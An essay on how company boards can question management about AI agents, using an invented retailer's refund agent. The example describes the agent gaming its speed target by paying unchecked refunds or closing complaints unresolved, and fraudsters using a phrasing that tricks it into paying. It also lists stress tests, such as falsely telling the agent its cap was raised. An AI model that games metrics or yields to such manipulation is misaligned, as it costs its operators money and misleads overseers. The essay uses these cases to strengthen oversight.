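Directors rarely learn how many dangerous test requests a reviewer rejected unless they ask. Management decides what goes into board papers, and a paper about a new AI agent is more likely to describe its savings than its failed tests. Directors' associations, law firms and accountants have therefore published lists of questions for boards. The lists are a reasonable start, but a manager can answer many of them truthfully without revealing how an agent could go wrong.

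### What the published lists cover

The AICD gives directors 16 questions and 16 "governance red flags" on strategy, accountability, risk and technology. The Governance Institute of Australia's white paper includes 14 questions by the law firm Mallesons, most of them about agents. KPMG has 13 questions, and Evans and colleagues combine a checklist for AI in general with a few pointed questions about agents. *Implementing AI Governance* (Sandlin, Ludwig and van Giffen, 2025), a guide for NACD on AI in general, mostly describes signs of good and bad practice and suggests figures to track.

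All five publications recommend that someone in management be accountable for AI and that boards look at vendors. Most also recommend that directors know where the company uses AI, but many directors don't. According to Sandlin and colleagues, only 21% of boards said they had done an audit to find out.

| List | Most useful question or advice | Main omission |
|---|---|---|
| AICD | Whether risk appetite should differ between uses of AI | Detail on agents, which only one question mentions |
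| Governance Institute of Australia | Whether human oversight works in practice | What would reopen an agent's approval |
| Evans and colleagues | What the company will never let agents do | How the company measures an agent's success |
| KPMG | What AI systems may do and who is responsible for them | What would reopen an agent's approval |
| Sandlin and colleagues | Whether pilots have success thresholds set in advance | Limits on what an agent may do |

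None of the lists includes a question about what an agent might sacrifice to meet its target, even though the Governance Institute of Australia and Evans and colleagues both discuss this danger elsewhere in the same publications.

A manager could also answer many of the questions with just "yes" or "no", including 13 of the AICD's 16. Evans and colleagues ask whether the company has a documented AI governance framework, and KPMG asks whether management has "clearly defined" when to escalate problems and how to shut systems down. A manager can satisfy both by producing a policy document, even if nobody follows it.

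Mallesons asks whether human oversight is meaningful "and not just as a formality", and Evans and colleagues ask whether the company could shut down an agent immediately. A document is not enough to answer either question, and a manager could simply say yes, so directors also need to ask for evidence. KPMG says in the text around its list that management should be able to demonstrate that its supervision works in practice.

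None of the five publications offers evidence that boards using its questions have fewer failures. Sandlin and colleagues report that some practices, such as demonstrations of competitors' AI systems, led to more engaged board discussions, which is a much weaker result.

### An invented refund agent

Suppose an online retailer uses an AI agent to handle 1,000 complaints a day. The retailer has instructed the agent to cut the average handling time and lets it pay refunds of up to $200 without approval. On a normal day, the agent pays 300 refunds averaging $30, a total of $9,000. The average handling time has fallen from ten hours to 30 minutes, and the head of customer service is pleased.

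One Saturday, fraudsters discover a form of words that makes the agent pay without checking the order. They use software to submit false claims for $200 each, and the agent pays 3,000 of them an hour. Staff notice after six hours, by which time the retailer has lost:

3,000 refunds an hour × 6 hours × $200 = $3.6 million

No refund exceeded $200, so the agent never broke its limit. If the payment system had also enforced a daily cap of $20,000 on total refunds, it would have stopped paying after at most 100 false refunds, or about two minutes. The table's figures are for fraud that begins at midnight.

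| Time until staff stop the fraud | Loss with only the $200 limit | Largest loss with a $20,000 daily cap as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $600,000 | $20,000 |
| 6 hours | $3.6 million | $20,000 |
| 1 day | $14.4 million | $20,000 |
| 3 days | $43.2 million | $60,000 |

Once the agent reaches the cap, customers with genuine claims must wait for staff to pay them. The cap also resets each midnight, so the retailer keeps losing money until someone investigates. Still, it turns a potentially ruinous loss into a small one. The directors don't have to think of the cap themselves, but they do have to ask management a question that, if answered honestly, would reveal that there isn't one.

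### Goals

Directors can start by asking what the company has told the agent to achieve, how it measures success, and what the agent could sacrifice to score well. The retailer's agent scores well by closing complaints quickly. It can do this by paying customers without checking their claims, or by closing complaints without resolving them, much as the agent in Evans and colleagues' example cancelled unresolved requests.

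The Governance Institute of Australia recommends that companies formally rank defined obligations, such as obeying the law and treating people fairly, above numerical targets. The retailer could count a complaint as resolved only if the customer does not complain again within 30 days. It could also exclude cases where a reviewer finds that the agent paid an unjustified refund or refused one the customer was owed.

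The directors should ask for the exact wording of the goal and the scoring rule, because a manager's summary may leave out the part that causes trouble. They also need at least one figure that would get worse if the agent were taking shortcuts, such as repeat complaints or refunds per 100 complaints. Reviewers could check a random sample of cases as well as the 50 fastest, where shortcuts are most likely to appear.

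A weak answer would be, "It improves the customer experience, and handling time is down 95%." Nobody could object to that aim, and the only figure is the one the retailer told the agent to improve.

In a stronger answer, the head of customer service might say that refunds have risen from 22 to 30 per 100 complaints since the agent's launch. She might add that reviewers checked 200 refunds and found 30 unjustified, so she has changed the scoring rule. If 15% of the money the agent refunds is unjustified, the retailer is losing $1,350 a day, or nearly $500,000 a year. The $20,000 daily cap would never catch this because the agent's normal total is well below it. Strong answers often contain bad news, since managers who examine a working agent carefully will usually find something wrong.

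Managers may struggle with these questions if the company hasn't decided what it wants from AI. At a webinar to launch the AICD's guide, Nicholas Davis of the Human Technology Institute said that 90% of organisations in the institute's research were experimenting with AI, but only 20% had anything resembling a strategy (Shaw, 2026, *Governing AI in the agentic era*). Most of those strategies were really procurement plans. A company without a clear strategy may well give an agent whichever target is easiest to measure.

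### Constraints

Evans and colleagues suggest that directors ask, "What things won't we let AI agents do?" This is one of the best questions in any of the lists because management can't answer it with a general assurance. They suggest, for example, limiting transactions above a set value.

However, directors could ask the question and still miss the retailer's problem, because the retailer already has a threshold for each transaction. They could also miss it if they ask Mallesons' question about the risks of a "significant error", since no single false refund is significant.

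A director could find the missing cap by asking, "What is the most this agent could pay out in a day without breaking any of its limits?" With only the $200 limit, the answer depends on how many refunds the agent and the payment system can process. At 3,000 refunds an hour, the agent could pay out $14.4 million a day. A manager who has never worked out this figure has probably not set a limit on the total.

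The directors should also ask who set each limit. The retailer may have copied the $200 figure from the authority it gives its clerks. A clerk who handles 60 complaints a day can refund at most $12,000, so the clerk's working speed acts as an unwritten daily cap. The retailer lost this protection when it gave the same authority to a much faster agent. Different clerks also tend to make different mistakes. Panellists at the AICD's webinar warned that errors in automated systems can be far more correlated.

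If the vendor supplied the limit or the project team chose it, perhaps nobody responsible for the company's money has decided how much it can afford to lose. The best evidence that someone has is a written statement of the agent's authority. The Governance Institute of Australia wants boards and executives to approve one for each agent and keep it alongside the company's statements of risk appetite and tolerance for error. Approving every statement may be too much work for the board of a company with dozens of agents, but directors can at least read the statements for the agents they question managers about.

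If directors ask what limits apply to an AI agent that issues refunds, "It can't refund more than $200" is a true but weak answer. A strong answer would be that the agent can pay up to $200 per refund, issue one refund per order, refund only the card used for the purchase, and pay no more than $20,000 a day in total. It would also explain that the chief financial officer set the daily limit at just over twice the normal amount, and that only she can raise it. The limit of one refund per order stops the agent from paying a $600 claim in three parts.

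### Guardrails

For each limit, directors should ask what enforces it, when someone last tested it and what the test showed. Knight Capital's account limit failed because nothing enforced it. Simon Burns, a lawyer on the panel that Shaw describes, recommended combining an agent's instructions with hard technical controls on what it can access or change. He also advised companies to assume these controls will fail and to plan how they would detect and repair the damage.

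The retailer can test its cap in a copy of the payment system by submitting 150 refunds of $200 and checking that the system rejects the 101st. The tester should then look for ways around the cap:

- Submit half the claims by chat and half by email, to see whether both count towards the total.
- Run several copies of the agent at once. If ten copies each have their own counter, they can pay $200,000 a day between them.
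- Tell the agent that a manager has raised the cap.
- Ask a duty manager with no technical training to stop the agent, and time how long it takes.

Directors should see the test record, including failures, repairs and any retest. They could also ask to watch a test. According to the AICD, Westpac's executives attend monthly sessions where developers and product owners give live demonstrations instead of slides. Those sessions are for learning and are deliberately separate from risk oversight, but a board could use the same format to examine a control. A director should choose the test case, because a manager could pick one that is certain to pass.

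Directors can also ask about real cases. The Governance Institute of Australia says boards should oversee the sampling of live decisions, and that logs should allow the company to reconstruct each decision's inputs, outputs and data sources, the model version and any human intervention. A director could pick ten refunds from the previous month and ask staff to explain them. Staff should rely on the company's records, not the agent's own account. If they can explain only seven, the logs may be incomplete, even if all ten refunds were correct.

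"Our vendor has industry-leading guardrails" is a weak answer. Directors can follow up by asking, as Mallesons' list suggests, how far the company relies on vendors' claims without checking them. A strong answer might be: "We tested the cap on 3 March and found that refunds by email didn't count towards it. We fixed that on 5 March, and the retest passed. The alert took 11 minutes to reach a person, and we're still working towards our target of five."

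### Changes

An approval covers the agent that management described at the time. Evans and colleagues want companies to reassess an agent when any feature in its classification changes materially. The Governance Institute of Australia also recommends deciding which changes will trigger a reassessment, but warns that companies need some freedom to make changes without one. Neither gives a test for deciding which changes need a reassessment.

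The retailer could require a new approval for any change that lets the agent pay out more in a day or take a new kind of action. Raising the limit per refund from $200 to $500 would not increase the largest possible daily loss, provided the $20,000 cap held. Suspending the cap to handle returns after Christmas would raise that loss to $14.4 million, although the change might look like a routine seasonal adjustment. The rule covers only financial risk, so the retailer should also retest the agent whenever its model changes, in case it starts treating customers differently.

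Directors can ask what has changed since they approved the agent and which changes led management to review it. They will learn more from this than from asking whether the company has a process for approving changes, because almost every company has one. They can then compare the log of changes with the list of reviews. If the log is empty after six months, the retailer may have missed the vendor's updates.

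A weak answer would be that all changes go through change control. The head of customer service would give a strong answer if she said that there had been 14 changes since June, two of which had required a review. The vendor had updated the model without notice, but the retailer's daily tests detected the difference, and she paused refunds while her staff retested the agent. She had also refused the product team's request to let the agent issue gift cards, because the cards would not have counted towards the daily cap.

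A company can also acquire new agents without anyone making a formal request. In the Governance Institute of Australia's white paper, SEEK describes a platform on which any employee can create an agent. The agent can access only information its creator is already allowed to see, and employees must complete an assessment before expanding its capabilities. A board could not examine every agent, but it could ask management to report any that gain the power to spend money or contact customers.

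### What to record and what to test independently

If the directors discover that the retailer has no daily cap, the minutes should record what they asked, what management answered, what evidence they saw and what they decided. The minutes might say that the head of customer service had set no total limit on refunds, that the board asked the chief financial officer to introduce a cap of $20,000 within 14 days, and that internal audit would test it. Until then, staff would approve every refund. Lowering the limit per refund to $50 would be a poor temporary measure, because the agent could still pay out $150,000 an hour.

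A minute that says only "the board noted the report" leaves out all of this. A fuller record can help directors show that they took their oversight duty seriously, and it lets the next meeting begin by checking whether the cap exists. Minutes do not need to be word for word, but they should record any evidence that management could not provide, since its absence may explain a later decision to restrict the agent.

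It also helps to record how reliable the evidence was. SEEK is exploring labels that show whether a person has verified AI-generated content, reviewed part of it or not checked it at all. A board could ask for similar labels on the figures in its papers, so that directors know whether a person checked the agent's error rate or it came straight from an AI summary.

Independent testers should concentrate on the claims that would harm the company most if they were false. The retailer's testers should check that the cap works however a customer makes a claim, that staff can stop the agent quickly, that the logs are complete, and that the reported share of unjustified refunds is accurate. The Governance Institute of Australia says internal auditors should treat agents as a governance issue, not only an IT issue, and should check whether agents stay within their delegated authority. It suggests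 outside assurance or certification for higher-risk uses.

The audit committee should decide what the testers examine. Sandlin and colleagues warn against "circular governance", in which the people being overseen set the terms of the oversight. If the head of customer service chooses the tester, the sample and the pass mark, the test gives the board little more than her own opinion.

### What must reach the board between meetings

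Sandlin and colleagues think quarterly reports on AI may be too infrequent, and suggest monthly reports or, in some cases, reports every two weeks. That would help directors follow the work, but a six-hour fraud would be over before the next report. The board therefore needs to agree in advance which events management must report immediately. The retailer could adopt Boeing's 24-hour target for these events:

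- A guardrail fails, even if the company loses no money.
- The agent causes losses above $100,000 or harms more than 1,000 customers.
- Staff cannot stop the agent within ten minutes of deciding to do so.
- The agent may have broken the law, or a regulator asks about it.
- Someone raises, suspends or removes a limit that the board requested.

The first report could go to the chair of the responsible committee, who would decide whether the directors need to meet. Reaching the daily cap is not on the list because it shows that the cap worked. The chief financial officer should hear about it at once, but the directors can wait for the next report unless it keeps happening.

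Guardrail failures that cause no loss are on the list because they may be an early warning, like the alert OpenAI received in June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face. A board that hears only about large losses will miss such warnings. But if the list is too broad, directors may stop paying attention to the reports.

### Refusing or suspending an agent

A board should refuse to approve an agent if management cannot say how much harm the agent could do in a day, cannot stop it, or has no way to discover its mistakes. Management can often correct these faults within weeks, so a refusal may only delay the agent. A permanent refusal makes more sense if an agent could cause serious and irreversible harm, particularly to vulnerable people, and no technical limit could prevent it. The refund agent does not call for a permanent refusal, because a cap can limit the loss to an amount the retailer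 can afford.

Managers should have the authority to suspend an agent without waiting for the board. The board should step in if managers fail to act when a guardrail has failed for unknown reasons, the logs have stopped working, or management has repeatedly missed repair deadlines. Before the agent is restarted, the board should ask management to explain the cause and to have the repair tested by someone outside the team that made it.

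Suspending the agent can also harm customers. If a clerk handles 60 complaints a day, the retailer needs 17 clerks to replace the agent. If it has kept only six, the backlog will grow by 640 complaints a day. Evans and colleagues therefore say boards should find out whether the company has a plan for serving customers while an agent is off.

The retailer could leave the agent running without its payment tool. The agent would still read complaints and draft replies, while staff approved the refunds. At two minutes each, 300 refunds a day would take ten hours of work, which two people could manage.

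The conditions for suspending an agent are easier to agree on before it starts work, because managers may find reasons to keep it going once it is saving money. Sandlin and colleagues treat reluctance to end underperforming pilots as a red flag, along with running several pilots without success thresholds.

### When questions turn into management

Some directors and executives will object that questions about caps and test dates draw the board into management. The risk is real, because if directors start designing an agent's controls, managers may leave the difficult decisions to them, and the board will then be supervising its own work.

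Directors can avoid this by asking about results and limits while leaving the methods to management. The retailer's board may ask how much the agent could lose and refuse to accept a loss of more than $20,000 a day. Management should decide how the payment system counts refunds and how to word the agent's instructions. Boards already work this way when they set a spending limit for a chief executive instead of approving each purchase. Evans and colleagues expect that boards will need to be more involved than usual in the short term, which seems reasonable while companies have little experience with agents.

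The objection about time is harder to answer. If the retailer had 40 agents, spending five minutes on each of the four subjects for every agent would take the board more than 13 hours. A committee with only about four hours a year for AI could examine two or three agents closely, ask management to answer the same questions in writing for the others, and have internal auditors check a sample of the answers. KPMG suggests closer oversight of systems that materially affect financial reporting, customers, prices, credit decisions or regulatory disclosures. Directors could use those criteria, and the most each agent could lose in a day, to choose which agents to examine closely.

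These questions require little technical knowledge. Directors do not need to know how a language model works to see the danger in allowing 3,000 payments an hour with no total limit. Davis said at the AICD's webinar that directors should move beyond learning how to prompt a chatbot and understand autonomy, delegation and decision rights. Most directors have dealt with the last two throughout their careers.

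### Rehearsed answers

Managers can also read the published lists of questions, so after a few meetings every board paper about an agent might include a polished paragraph on its goals, constraints and guardrails, whether or not anyone had checked them.

Preparation is useful when a manager who expects a question about the cap tests the cap before the meeting. Directors should worry about managers who prepare only the wording of their answers. Directors can make this harder by asking for records that staff create in the normal course of work, such as logs and test results, and by choosing cases during the meeting. They can also put the same question separately to the executive, the person who runs the agent and the internal auditor. If the executive says staff can stop the agent in two minutes and the operator says nobody has tried, the board can ask for a test.

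A surprise exercise is even harder to rehearse for. Sandlin and colleagues describe a company whose directors took part in a simulated crisis over an AI discrimination lawsuit. Independent experts led the exercise, which revealed gaps in the company's processes. The retailer's board could arrange something similar for management. An outside expert would call the duty manager at 2 a.m. on a Saturday and say that the agent appeared to be paying 3,000 refunds an hour. The expert would then record how long the manager took to check the claim, find someone with authority to stop the agent, and show in a test system that the shutdown worked.
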